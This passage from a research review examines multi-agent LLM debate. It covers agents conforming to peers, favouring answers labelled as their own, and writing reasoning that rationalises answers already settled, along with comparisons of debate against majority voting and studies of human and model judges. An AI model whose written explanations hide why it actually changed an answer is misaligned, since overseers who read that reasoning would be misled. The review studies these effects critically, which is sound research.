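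Agents also favored responses labeled as their own, which is harder to defend. Batra and colleagues swapped the labels on two responses so that a peer's response appeared as the agent's own earlier one. The odds that the agent gave that response's answer rose by a factor of 2.1 to 3.7, depending on the model, although the wording hadn't changed. Moving the response to another place in the prompt made almost no difference. An early verdict therefore has an advantage in these debates just because the agent reads it as its own.

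### Changes made on reading

Batra and colleagues also asked when an agent's answer changes. They collected responses in which an agent had abandoned its previous answer, removed everything it had written in that turn, and used a forced readout to see what it would have answered after reading its peers' messages. They did the same with agents that had changed their answers while reflecting alone. The forced answer already matched the new answer in these shares of cases:

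| Model | After reading peers | Reflecting alone |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4% | 22.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% | 35.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 48.5% | 12.6% |

In about half to two-thirds of the answer changes during debate, the new answer was available before the agent wrote any reasoning. Batra and colleagues conclude that the reasoning in these cases often elaborates a decision the agent has already made. Agents that changed their answers while reflecting usually needed to write some reasoning before they reached the new answer.

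The comparison isn't entirely even, because in a debate a peer has usually just put the new answer in the prompt, while an agent reflecting alone sees only the answer it is about to give up. A forced readout could copy the peer's answer without the agent having settled on it. Batra and colleagues note that agents that kept their answers gave the same answer in 97 to 99 percent of forced readouts, so the method doesn't simply favor early changes. But many of those agents probably had no disagreeing peer whose answer the readout could have copied.

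Batra and colleagues ran two further checks on Qwen. Inserting neutral filler before the forced answer left the gap between debate and reflection intact, so the amount of text in between didn't cause it. Inserting the model's reasoning about a different question shrank the gap from 43 points to 5, which they take as evidence that the effect doesn't survive arbitrary reasoning. But most of the shrinkage came from the reflecting agents, whose match rate rose from 22 to 48 percent, while the debating agents' rate fell from 65 to 53 percent. Many of the questions have only two options, so any departure from the earlier answer counts as a match. The irrelevant reasoning may have pushed both groups toward answering at random.

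The experiment also looked only at answers that ended up changing, so it can't measure how often an agent would have changed its answer immediately but kept it after writing out its reasoning. Writing can prevent errors this way, as Zhou and colleagues' model recovered from nearly every planted wrong answer once it could keep writing. Batra and colleagues' result is therefore compatible with written reasoning sometimes protecting a model from a bad argument.

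Even taken at face value, the 65 percent figure doesn't measure conformity or ratification. When an agent reads a message and changes its answer in response, the exchange has not simply ratified its early verdict. The change counts as updating if the content of the argument caused it, whether or not the agent wrote anything before changing its answer. A person can also see that an objection is right while reading it and explain why afterward.

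When a model reads, each piece of text passes through many layers of the network. Batra and colleagues traced part of this process by blocking the model's access to its peers' messages at different points in the text. Blocking access only at the position where the model gives its answer removed about 20 to 30 percent of the peers' influence. Blocking access from all the text after the messages removed 80 percent in Qwen and all of it in Llama and Gemma. Most of the influence must therefore have passed through the model's processing of the intervening text, which includes its own previous response. This counts against the idea that the model simply copied a letter from a message at the last moment, though it doesn't prove that the model weighed the argument.

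The timing does affect how much a reader can learn from the written response. If the agent repeats the argument that persuaded it, its explanation may be accurate even though it came late. If it went along with a peer because of the peer's label or answer and then wrote out a derivation, the derivation is a rationalization. Because the two responses could be identical, a reader who wants to know why the agent changed its answer would learn more from experiments that altered the peer's message than from the agent's explanation.

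### Switching while keeping the original premise

Ni and Zou looked for signs that a model had changed only its stated answer. In the Sagrada Familia example, when the peers give only their answer, nobody writes "Spain", so the model has to infer it to get to "Madrid". Ni and Zou used a method called the Jacobian lens, which translates activity in the middle of a network into words the model is close to producing. They checked whether "Spain" was among the top 100 words when a model began to answer "Rome".

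The original premise often still appeared after a model switched to its peers' answer. It appeared more often than an unrelated premise by 85 points in Qwen3.5-4B, 22 points in Qwen3.6-27B and 24 points in Gemma-4-E4B. In Llama-3.1-8B, the difference was only 3 points, but it rose to 25 when the prompt hid the model's earlier answer. Ni and Zou call an agent that switches its answer but keeps its original premise a silent dissenter, and they argue that a stated consensus can exaggerate how far agents agree.

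The term "dissenter" overstates the evidence, as Ni and Zou partly acknowledge by saying it refers to a premise and not a belief. A model can work out "Spain" from the question alone, whatever answer it then gives. The activations also contained the premise behind the peers' answer, in this case Italy. When Ni and Zou strengthened the signal for the original premise, the two Qwen models returned to their first answer, but Gemma didn't, even though its signal was about as easy to read as the larger Qwen's. Only the Qwen models, then, showed an effect of the retained premise on the answer. Their change of answer looks like conformity, as when a juror votes with the majority while still remembering the facts that pointed the other way.

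### Agreement that adds no independent support

When individual agents conform, their consensus is weaker evidence that an answer is correct. Batra and colleagues compared three rounds of debate with three rounds of separate reflection on questions with reference answers. The share of questions on which all three agents gave the same wrong answer rose from 6.6 to 9.8 percent in Qwen, from 11.8 to 19.2 percent in Llama, and by 3.6 percentage points in Gemma. When the opening majority was wrong, all three agents ended the debate on that wrong answer 76 percent of the time in both Qwen and Llama, compared with 54 percent in Qwen and 43 percent in Llama after separate reflection.

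As with juries, the opening majority usually won. Groups that began with a two-to-one split and ended unanimous settled on the majority's answer 73 to 83 percent of the time. The lone agent prevailed more often than jury minorities did in Kalven and Zeisel's study, though instability may account for some of those reversals.

To express how much independent evidence remained, Batra and colleagues estimated how strongly the three agents' errors went together. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the agents' correctness, three agents are worth

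$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{3}{1 + 2\rho}$$

independent voters. With no correlation that is 3, and if the agents are always right or wrong together, it is 1. After twelve rounds on questions that had divided them at the start, debating agents were worth 1.02 to 1.07 voters, while agents reflecting alone were worth 1.70 to 2.10.

When the value is near 1, the agents' final agreement can't be treated as independent confirmation of their answer. This doesn't mean they debated badly, because any group that ends unanimous scores 1, including one that examined every argument carefully and found the truth.

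One problem with suppressing conformity is that some of it is useful. Hao and colleagues took the 20% of model copies that seemed most likely to follow a peer and told them not to switch answers merely because others had chosen differently. Harmful switches fell by 1.4 points and beneficial ones by 2.1, with no detectable change in accuracy. In *Group Perspective Matters*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2026) instead train a controller to choose which peers each model reads.

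The benefits and harms also offset each other in the group's final answer. On the disputed questions, individual copies in Hao and colleagues' study were right 42.2 percent of the time after reconsidering alone and 45.9 percent after reading their peers' answers and reasoning. But across all 4,900 questions, the majority vote was right 77.35 percent of the time in both conditions. Compared with reconsidering alone, the exchange corrected 107 majority answers, made 107 others wrong, and used 57 percent more tokens.

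## Majority vote compared with debate

Debate can change many answers without improving the group's final answer. In Hao and colleagues' experiment, for example, the majority was right equally often with and without debate. The natural baseline for judging debate is the vote at round 0, before any debate takes place.

### Five agents on seven benchmarks

Choi and colleagues compared debate with this opening vote, using five copies of a model and seven benchmarks. The benchmarks covered arithmetic, school word problems, medicine, formal logic, everyday knowledge, choosing how a text continues, and picking the more helpful or less harmful of two texts. They ran debates with full, sparse and centralized communication for two, three and five rounds each, which makes nine debates per model. Average accuracy, in percent, was:

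| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 72.1 | 62.0 |
| Worst of the nine debates | 65.5 | 56.7 |
| Best of the nine debates | 73.8 | 69.9 |
| Vote before any debate | 76.9 | 72.4 |

Majority vote had a higher average score than all nine debates, even though picking the best debate after seeing the scores favors debate. More rounds usually made the results worse, and debates with a central agent did worse than one agent alone.

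For Qwen, though, the whole gap comes from 100 arithmetic problems. The vote got 99 percent of them right, and the debate with the best overall average got 76 percent. On the other six benchmarks, that debate averaged 73.4 percent and the vote 73.2. Llama's vote stayed about two points ahead of its best debate even without arithmetic. So debate added little or nothing to the vote on most of these tasks. Some of Qwen's drop in arithmetic accuracy under debate may be an artifact, because Choi and colleagues capped replies at 512 tokens, which could have cut off longer ones before they reached an answer.

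Whether debate or majority vote scores higher can depend on how researchers extract answers from the agents' replies. Earlier experimenters used fixed rules that sometimes missed a correct answer. With the rules Du and colleagues had used, Qwen agents scored 75.3 percent on the school word problems with debate and 67.0 percent with a vote. When Choi and colleagues told the agents to end with their answer in a set format, debate scored 88.7 percent and the vote scored 94.0 percent. Some of the gains in earlier papers may therefore have come from answers being easier to extract after a debate, rather than from agents correcting mistakes.

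### Larger and newer models

Choi and colleagues found little sign that stronger models make better use of arguments than Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, two small models from 2024. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 got 94.3 percent of the word problems right with a vote and 94.0 percent with its best debate. Debates among three copies of GPT-4 ended within two points of the opening vote on all four benchmarks the team tried. Giving the agents different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, may have helped on medicine, where the best debates scored 84.2 percent and the vote 82.4 percent, a difference of five questions.

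Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, compared a vote among seven answers with a two-round debate among three agents, using Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini on three mathematics tests. Of the six comparisons, the vote won four and tied one. Debate won the other, by 86.4 to 84.7 percent, with GPT-4.1 mini on the hardest problems. On 500 competition problems, Gemini answered 80.0 percent correctly alone, 86.4 percent with the vote and 74.8 percent with debate, which used more than twice as many tokens as the vote.

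The vote had seven final ballots and the debate only three, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the exchange. Working alone, GPT-4.1 mini also scored higher on the hardest problems (79.8 percent) than on the general set (73.0 percent), which is odd and may mean that the scoring missed some right answers.

*Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (November 2026) includes an experiment comparing a single agent with groups of three to seven debating agents. The single agent scored 90.8 percent on MMLU, and the groups scored between 90.8 and 92.6 percent. On a test of reading legal contracts, the single agent scored 83.4 percent and the groups about 80 percent. Groups of seven wrote 4.5 to 6 times as many tokens as the single agent. Because the comparison is with one agent and not with a vote among the agents before they debate, even the small gain on MMLU may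 come from having more attempts rather than from the debate.

Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini were old by late 2026, so these results can't show whether the leading models of that time gain more from debate.

### A model in which agents only count answers

To explain their results, Choi and colleagues built a mathematical model of debate. At round $t$, agent $i$ has a positive number $\alpha_{i,t}^{(k)}$ for each possible answer $k$, and the larger the number, the more likely the agent is to give that answer. If answer 1 is correct, the agent's belief in it is

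$$p_{i,t} = \frac{\alpha_{i,t}^{(1)}}{\sum_k \alpha_{i,t}^{(k)}},$$

which is also its chance of answering correctly. The agent then reads the answers of its neighbors, a set $\mathcal{N}(i)$ that includes the agent itself. If $c_{i,t}^{(k)}$ of them gave answer $k$, it adds that count to its own number:

$$\alpha_{i,t}^{(k)} = \alpha_{i,t-1}^{(k)} + c_{i,t}^{(k)}.$$

The theorem's one condition is that the neighbors' average belief in the correct answer equals the agent's own, $p_{i,t-1}$. The expected share of neighbors who answer correctly is then also $p_{i,t-1}$. The agent adds these answers to numbers that already have that proportion, so its belief in the correct answer is a martingale, meaning that the expected value of $p_{i,t}$ is $p_{i,t-1}$.

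In the gem problem, suppose an agent's numbers are 3 for the right answer, 595, and 2 for 560, so its belief in 595 is 0.6. If five agents with this belief answer, on average three say 595 and two say 560, which changes (3, 2) to (6, 4) and leaves the belief at 0.6. In about 8 percent of debates, all five say 595, which gives (8, 2) and a belief of 0.8. In 23 percent, exactly two say 595, which gives (5, 5) and a belief of 0.5. The agent's belief changes in about 65 percent of debates, but the rises and falls cancel out on average.

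The theorem concerns individual agents, and a majority vote can still be more accurate than a single agent. Five independent agents who are each right 60 percent of the time produce a correct majority 68.3 percent of the time. If the same agents debate for one round and then vote, the figure falls to 66.7 percent, although each is still right 60 percent of the time. Debate makes their answers more alike, so the others are less likely to outvote one agent's error. Even in a model where debate doesn't change each agent's expected accuracy, it can lower the group's. The unanimous errors that Batra and colleagues found are a more extreme case of the same problem.

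The theorem's condition holds when identical agents all read one another. It can fail when each agent reads only some of the others, because agents that see different answers form different beliefs. It can also fail when the agents are different models, but the group's combined belief still stays constant if all the agents read one another and hold their initial beliefs equally firmly.

The theorem's most important assumption is that models count their peers' answers and ignore the reasoning behind them. A peer that writes out 175 + 140 + 280 adds one to the count for 595, as does a peer that gives 595 with no explanation or reaches it by two mistakes that cancel out. Real models don't behave quite like this. Ni and Zou's models, for instance, mostly rejected a wrong answer when their peers' reasoning contained a visible contradiction. The theorem proves that counting can't improve beliefs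 on average, but experiments are needed to determine whether debating models do much more than count.

### What a flat average means

The update that Choi and colleagues call Bayesian suits someone estimating how often a group gives each answer, much as one might estimate the mix of colors in an urn by drawing balls from it. A rational agent trying to learn which answer is true would instead ask how much more likely a peer is to say 595 if 595 is right than if it is wrong.

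A rational reasoner's belief is a martingale only from its own point of view. Its belief in the correct answer should rise on average, as it did from 0.6 to 0.74 in the earlier example. If the average belief in the correct answer stays flat, debate brought no net information about the truth, and the flat average is not evidence that the agents updated rationally. Individual agents may still have changed their beliefs, with corrections and new errors equally common.

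Choi and colleagues tested the prediction that accuracy stays flat by tracking the five agents' average over rounds 1 to 5. For Qwen, it stayed at 80 percent on medicine but fell from 49 to 40 percent on formal logic. On arithmetic, a lone Qwen agent was right 81 percent of the time, but the five agents averaged only 54 percent in round 1. On word problems, the figures were 87 and 77 percent. Choi and colleagues label the independent answers round 0, so the first exchange may have caused these drops before the tracked rounds began. The theorem predicts no such fall, so something other than neutral counting must have happened on these two benchmarks.

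To see how much debate could gain, the researchers fixed an agent's answer as soon as it was right, which requires knowing the correct answer. Qwen's average accuracy rose to 82.9 percent after five rounds, six points above the opening majority vote. They also tried two rules that don't require the correct answer. Under one, an agent keeps its answer if it matches the previous round's majority, and under the other, it adopts the majority's answer 30 percent of the time. Both raised the average accuracy of a two-round debate from about 73 to 76 percent, still slightly below the opening vote. These rules work by making agents conform, so they protect the opening vote's result without helping the arguments improve on it.

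A debate may also contain useful information that is lost in its final vote. *Minority Sentinel* (He, 2026) reports that in debates among three different models, the minority was right in about a quarter of the cases where the models disagreed. A small classifier trained on the debate logs decided when to overturn the majority, and 81.2 percent of its reversals were correct. A language model in the same role introduced more errors than it fixed. The classifier's success suggests that the logs can help identify when the minority is right, though the useful signal may be the debaters' behavior rather than the quality of their arguments.

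### A rival theorem in which reasons count

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, reach the opposite conclusion, that debate beats the opening vote. Their model treats a peer's whole response as evidence about how to understand the problem. An understanding, which they call a latent concept $\theta$, might be that the 35 in the gem problem applies only to the rubies. After reading the question $x$ and the responses $z_1, \dots, z_n$, an agent gives each concept a probability

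$$P(\theta \mid x, z_1, \dots, z_n) \propto P(x \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)\prod_{j=1}^{n} P(z_j \mid \theta).$$

A response that correctly doubles 140 to get the number of emeralds is more likely under the right concept than under a wrong one, so reading it should move the agent toward the right answer.

The theorem assumes that the right concept makes correct answers more likely and fits the question best, and that no agent rules it out in advance. It also assumes that responses are independent given the concept, which is doubtful when copies of one model read one another's responses. At least one opening response must also be a "correct seed", meaning that it fits the right concept better than it fits any other.

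Even with these conditions, the proof has two weak steps. First, a correct seed doesn't guarantee progress. If one of seven responses favors the right concept by 2 to 1 and the other six favor the same wrong concept by 2 to 1, the formula multiplies the odds of the right concept by $2 \times (1/2)^6 = 1/32$. Second, Hu and colleagues prove that responses with a seed are better than responses without one, but treat this as proof that every round improves on the last.

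The other problem is that the proof assumes a majority vote is at most slightly more accurate than the average agent, with the difference becoming negligible in large groups. When agents are independent and usually right, the vote's advantage instead grows with the size of the group. If each agent is right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right 68 percent of the time in a group of five and about 98 percent of the time in a group of 101. The argument could at best show that debate makes the average agent more accurate, which doesn't establish that debate beats a vote.

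The experiments are more favorable to debate than the proof is. Hu and colleagues had seven copies of a model debate for up to ten rounds, mostly on tasks such as deciding which of two responses is better. Debate beat majority vote in 15 of 22 comparisons, lost in 6 and tied in 1. The largest gain was 4.1 points, for Gemini 2.0 Flash on judging whether responses follow instructions. The largest loss was 7.8 points, for Llama 3.1-8B on judging whether statements about sports are plausible. Gemini gained on all six benchmarks, by an average of 2.1 points, which is about the standard error on a typical score.

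Gemini's debates also did much worse than its votes in Yoa and colleagues' mathematics test, so the model alone doesn't determine the result. Debate may help more with comparing two responses than with a calculation each agent can do alone, because in a comparison one agent can point out a flaw the others missed. This is only a guess, since the two teams' prompts and group sizes also differed.

### Adding confidence and variety

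Other researchers accept Choi and colleagues' model but try to break its symmetry. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents state their confidence from 0 to 10. They proved that expected belief in the right answer rises if the agents are identical, they all read one another, and more confident answers are more often right. In their model, a peer's answer counts in proportion to its confidence. If the earlier agent with the numbers (3, 2) reads three correct answers weighted 0.8 each and two wrong answers weighted 0.5 each, its numbers become (5.4, 3) and its belief in the right answer rises from 0.6 to 0.64. With the two weights swapped, so that the wrong answers are the more confident ones, the numbers become (4.5, 3.6) and belief falls to 0.56.

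Because models are often confidently wrong, Zhu and colleagues trained theirs to report confidence accurately and to use it when revising an answer. They also made the opening answers more varied by sampling ten and keeping the five with the most distinct results. Their theorem says this makes success at least as likely, provided that debates with more distinct answers succeed at least as often. Averaged over their six benchmarks, accuracy in percent was:

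| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain debate | 70.3 | 66.7 |
| Vote before debate | 74.3 | 68.5 |
| Debate from varied answers | 74.9 | 69.5 |
| Debate with trained confidence | 75.5 | 70.9 |
| Debate with both | 76.0 | 70.8 |

Choosing varied opening answers raised the share of Qwen's debates that began with at least one right answer from 79 to 91 percent, but final accuracy was only 0.6 points above the vote. Choosing for variety also weakens a good majority. If seven of ten sampled answers are 595 and the other three are all different, the chosen five include 595 only twice. The method also samples twice as many opening answers as the vote, so a vote among all ten would be a fairer comparison.

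The gains from confidence are larger, but part of them may come from the extra training. Zhu and colleagues checked this by training agents to pick the best answer without any reward for accurate confidence. Starting from varied answers, these agents averaged 74.0 percent for Qwen and 70.0 percent for Llama, so the confidence reward itself seems to add about 2 points for Qwen and 1 point for Llama. A vote among the trained agents would show how much the exchange added. Weighting by confidence only makes some votes count more, and in the theorem the peers' arguments still have no effect.

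### Training agents to assess arguments

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, add reasons to the counting model directly. After reading its peers, an agent makes a "private critique", which adds a total of $m$ to its numbers, divided among the answers according to how good they now look. Let $\delta$ be the amount the critique is expected to add to the right answer beyond its current share, $m\,p_{i,t-1}$. Under Choi and colleagues' condition,

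$$E[p_{i,t}] = p_{i,t-1} + \frac{\delta}{S + m + w\,|\mathcal{N}(i)|},$$

where $S$ is the sum of the agent's numbers before the round, $w$ is the weight it gives each answer it reads, and $|\mathcal{N}(i)|$ is the number of those answers.

Suppose the critique adds 0.9 to the (3, 2) agent's number for 595 and 0.1 to its number for 560, and the five answers split 3 to 2 with a weight of 1 each. The agent's numbers become (6.9, 4.1), and its belief in 595 rises from 0.6 to 0.63. If the critique is no better than what the agent already believed, $\delta$ is zero and the average stays flat. The formula shows that debate helps if models can assess arguments, but not that they can. The guaranteed gain per round shrinks as the agent's numbers grow, and the agents' errors become more alike, so Liu and colleagues expect debate to peak early.

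To improve how models critique solutions in debate, researchers sampled several solutions to a mathematics problem, showed the model one with the most common answer and one with the second most common, and rewarded it for ending with the right answer. They varied the order so that the model couldn't learn to favor whichever solution came first or second. With ordinary training, five copies of Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 54.2 percent on four mathematics tests with a majority vote and 53.6 percent after one round of debate. With the new training, the vote reached 56.7 percent and debate 61.6 percent, a gain of 4.9 points over the vote. For the 4-billion-parameter version, the new training increased debate's gain over the vote from 0.1 to 3.5 points.

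This is the best evidence here that an exchange can beat the opening vote by a useful margin. The model saw one solution on each side in training, so it couldn't succeed by counting answers. But it could have ignored both solutions and solved the problem again, and Liu and colleagues' comparison has no reflection control to rule this out.

A larger vote did better still. When Liu and colleagues took 32 answers per problem from the same trained model (4 on the easiest test), the majority was right 65.0 percent of the time on average, compared with 61.6 percent for the debate. The debate needed only ten responses, so it may still be the better choice when compute is limited, but checking this would require comparing it with a vote among ten answers.

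### Debating only when an agent is unsure

Yoa and colleagues argue that Choi's and Hu's theorems describe different situations, with debate neither helping nor hurting when similar agents exchange similar answers, but able to correct mistakes when one agent has a good answer that another lacks. Their method therefore has a leader agent answer alone, then checks the probabilities of the tokens in its answer. If these suggest the answer is uncertain, the leader gets a response from one peer that challenges it, then, if necessary, from a second that offers support and a third that acts as an expert.

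If the leader is unsure on a fraction $u$ of questions, a consulted peer has a correct seed in at least a fraction $\rho$ of those cases, and such a seed raises accuracy by at least $\delta$, the method is guaranteed to beat the leader alone by at least $u\rho\delta$. If $u$ is 20 percent, $\rho$ is 50 percent and $\delta$ is 30 points, the guaranteed gain is 3 points. The proof also assumes that consulting peers who lack a correct seed does no harm on average, which the previous section's conformity results make doubtful.

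With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the method solved 87.2 percent of the 500 competition problems and the seven-answer vote solved 86.4 percent, a difference of four problems. The method used 1,100 tokens per problem, while the vote used 5,200. The leader's answers were right more often when its confidence was higher. Across Gemini and GPT-4.1 mini, 85.5 percent of answers were right when their least likely token had a probability of at least 0.99, compared with 50.9 percent when that probability was below 0.50.

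Another way to save tokens is to stop a debate once more rounds seem unlikely to matter. Hu and colleagues stopped when the distribution of correct judgments had settled, usually after four to seven rounds instead of ten, and lost at most about one point of accuracy. Their rule counts correct judgments, so it needs questions with known answers. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) describes a rule that estimates whether the agents are heading for consensus. After calibration on real debates, it stopped 98 percent of school word problems after one round but let 99.5 percent of MMLU questions run to the limit, so the savings may depend heavily on the kind of question.

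## Whether debate corrects judges who start out wrong

In judged debate, only the judge is supposed to change their mind. Debate matters most when the judge starts out wrong, since a judge who already knows the answer doesn't need it. To study these cases, researchers have to record the judge's verdict before the debate as well as after it.

### People judging unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues chose ten developments in science and technology that most people know little about, including nuclear fusion, images of black holes and supersonic aircraft. For each topic, they wrote a true and a false general belief, then ten narrower questions, each with a true statement that fits the true belief and a false statement that fits the false one. For example, someone who thinks nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft will probably reject the true statement that the United States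 banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The false statement is that the country paid for exploratory research and concluded that such flights weren't viable.

The researchers first asked participants about the general belief and aimed for roughly equal numbers of people with true and false beliefs, so that they could see judges move in both directions. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for the two statements over three rounds. For comparison, other judges questioned a single advocate, a format called consultancy. The study had 507 participants across five experiments: one with a single advocate, two with debates and judges working alone, and two in which judges also discussed the debate with others.

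Among the 92 people who read a debate and then answered the same question again, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent (p = .028). Nineteen people switched from wrong to right, and four from right to wrong. Among the 80 people who heard one advocate, accuracy did not really change (51.3 to 48.8 percent), but average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

The gain from debate is less impressive than it looks, because these judges started below 50 percent on two-option questions. Guessing at random the second time would have raised their accuracy to 50 percent on average, and 92 random guesses often reach 57.6 percent. But guessing is unlikely to have produced such lopsided changes. If the 23 people who switched had been a random sample of the group, about 13 or 14 would have gone from wrong to right and 9 or 10 the other way.

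The two experiments with discussion add data, because those judges also read a debate and answered again before they talked to anyone. Across all three experiments, the accuracy of 324 judges rose from 48.5 to 58.6 percent after they read a debate. Of these judges, 58 switched from a wrong answer to the right one, and 25 switched from right to wrong. A gain of 10 points is therefore a better estimate than 16, and with this many people the final accuracy is clearly above chance.

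People with the false general belief improved the most. In the first debate experiment, their accuracy rose from 20 to 44.4 percent, while the accuracy of people with the true belief rose from 61.7 to 70.2 percent. Each group had fewer than 50 people, and neither change was statistically significant on its own. Those who began with the false belief were still wrong more than half the time afterward, so the debate seems to have weakened the belief's influence without removing it.

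In another experiment, 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same topic. Their accuracy rose from 50.6 percent before the debate to 58.4 percent afterward. Carro and colleagues say that the benefit of debate carried over to related questions, but the result was not significantly better than chance (p = 1.0 after correction for multiple tests). The questions before and after the debate also differed, so one set may have been easier. The researchers point out that final accuracy was almost the same as when judges answered the question they had seen debated. But the margin of error for that comparison runs from 13 points worse on the related question to 15 points better, which is consistent with either full transfer or none.

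### Debate compared with one advocate

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) also sorted judges by their prior beliefs. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 skeptics, who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks didn't work. The judges decided whether specific claims were true, for example that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. They could question the debaters, two copies of GPT-4o, which could cite both reliable and unreliable sources. The researchers also tested claims about climate, but only with AI models as judges.

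Accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent over 448 debates and went from 61.4 to 60.0 percent over 448 sessions with one advocate. The two belief groups started the debates almost equally accurate, at 64.2 percent for the mainstream group and 62.0 percent for the skeptics. Sorting people by their general views on COVID-19 therefore did not separate judges who were wrong about the claims from those who were right. Sorting them by their first answers does. The published figures from both studies give these rates:

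| What people judged | Right before | Right after | Wrong at first, then right | Right at first, then wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science claims, debate | 48.5% | 58.6% | 35% | 16% |
| Science claims, one advocate | 51.3% | 48.8% | 41% | 44% |
| COVID-19 claims, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% | 45% | 15% |
| COVID-19 claims, one advocate | 61.4% | 60.0% | 46% | 31% |

The last two columns show shares of the judges who started wrong and of those who started right, respectively. In both studies, a lone advocate corrected wrong judges at least as often as a debate did. Debate did better overall because far fewer judges gave up right answers.

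People often follow an advocate whom nobody contradicts. In the COVID-19 study, 75 percent of judges who started wrong changed their answer when the advocate argued for the truth. When the advocate argued for a falsehood, 51 percent of judges who started right gave up their answer. In a debate, by contrast, a judge who starts out right always hears someone defend that answer.

The COVID-19 comparison probably overstates debate's advantage somewhat. Rahman and colleagues ran the sessions with one advocate first, then invited 51 of the 68 judges back for the debates, favoring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Such people may be harder to mislead in any format. Carro and colleagues did not select their debate judges this way and found an even larger difference in how many right answers judges lost, so selection probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

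Debate also improved how well judges' confidence matched their accuracy. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's confidence that a claim is true (from 0 to 1) and the truth (0 if false, 1 if true), so lower is better. The score improved from 0.272 to 0.231 with debate and worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 with one advocate. Always answering "50 percent" would score 0.25, so even after a debate, judges' confidence was only slightly more informative than that.

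### What counts as a correction

A flip from wrong to right is a correction in the ordinary sense, but a count of such flips says little about a method that also produces flips from right to wrong. Let $a$ be the share of judges who start out right, $c$ the share of wrong judges whom the debate corrects, and $l$ the share of right judges who lose their answer. Accuracy then changes by

$$(1-a)\,c - a\,l,$$

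which is positive only if $a$ is below $c/(c+l)$. For the people in the science debates, $c$ was 0.35 and $l$ was 0.16, so the threshold is about 69 percent. Debate at these rates raises the accuracy of a group that starts at 48 percent. It would lower the accuracy of a group that starts at 85 percent, even though wrong judges would still be more than twice as likely as right ones to change their minds.

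If a company uses judges' verdicts to train a model, it needs accurate verdicts, so the net change matters most. The difference between $c$ and $l$ is more informative about whether judges respond to good arguments, because it doesn't depend on how many judges started out right. But it can't prove that the arguments' reasoning changed their minds, since a judge may switch to the right answer because the advocate for that answer sounded more confident. Neither study had judges answer again without hearing any arguments, so it is unclear how many of the flips in either direction would have happened anyway.

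### Model judges had less room to improve

Carro and colleagues also gave the science debates to model judges. For the five commercial models, judging without any assigned belief, the results were:

| Judge | Right before | Right after | Wrong at first, then right | Right at first, then wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 43% | 1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 43% | 0% |
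| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 63% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 30% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 18% | 10% |

Only GPT-5.2's change was statistically significant (p = .044), though Claude Sonnet 4's fall came close (p = .068). With one advocate, Claude had a larger and statistically significant drop, from 84.4 to 76.6 percent.

The researchers conclude from these results, and from others with weaker models, that people correct their judgments through debate but weaker AI models do not. The rates in the table don't support such a sharp contrast. Four of the five models corrected roughly as large a share of their errors as people did, or a larger one, and all five lost a smaller share of their right answers. The correction rates are rough, because each model started with only 14 to 30 wrong verdicts. But the main difference between people and these models is their initial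 accuracy. A group that started out 85 percent right and changed its answers at the same rates as the people in the science debates would have fallen to about 77 percent, slightly below Claude's final score.

That calculation assumes that the rates would stay the same for a group that knew more, and they might not. The questions that a knowledgeable judge gets wrong may be the hardest, and a judge who knows the subject should be harder to persuade to give up a right answer. Claude did keep its right answers more often than people did, but it corrected unusually few of its errors.

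Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge information the judge lacks. The facts behind the statements in their experiment were probably in the models' training data, whereas many of the human judges were reading about the topics for the first time. This would also explain why model judges gained from debate in Khan and colleagues' experiments, where only the debaters could read the story. The explanation seems right, so Carro and colleagues' results are weak evidence of how models would judge a debate on something they don't know.

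Three small open-weight models did worse. Gemma 3 4B's accuracy fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B each lost about 10 points, but those drops were not statistically significant. Much of the decline came from a preference for whichever argument came first. Llama was right 83 percent of the time when the case for the true statement came first and 42 percent when it came second. The figures for Gemma were 68 and 27 percent. Claude showed no preference for the first argument.

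### Models with an implanted false belief

Because the commercial models were mostly right from the start, the researchers also created judges who were mostly wrong. They wrote the false general belief into the model's instructions, then compared its verdicts before and after the debate:

| Judge told the false belief | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 16.7% | 5.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.1% | 8.1% |
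| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-4o | 17.7% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.5% | 20.2% |

People who held the false belief themselves improved by 24 points in the first debate experiment, more than any of these models. But the prompt instructed the models to "respond authentically from this perspective" and not to rely on general knowledge, though they could revise the belief if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that a model that kept the false belief may have been following the prompt.

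The debate may even have made the instruction easier to follow. Each debater had to argue from the general belief behind its statement, so a judge could tell from the transcript which statement fitted its assigned belief. This would explain why GPT-5.2 moved toward its assigned belief whether that belief was true or false. When the belief was true, its accuracy rose from 86.4 to 99.5 percent. These results are better evidence of how models handle conflicting instructions than of whether they can correct their own mistakes.

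### Panels of judges

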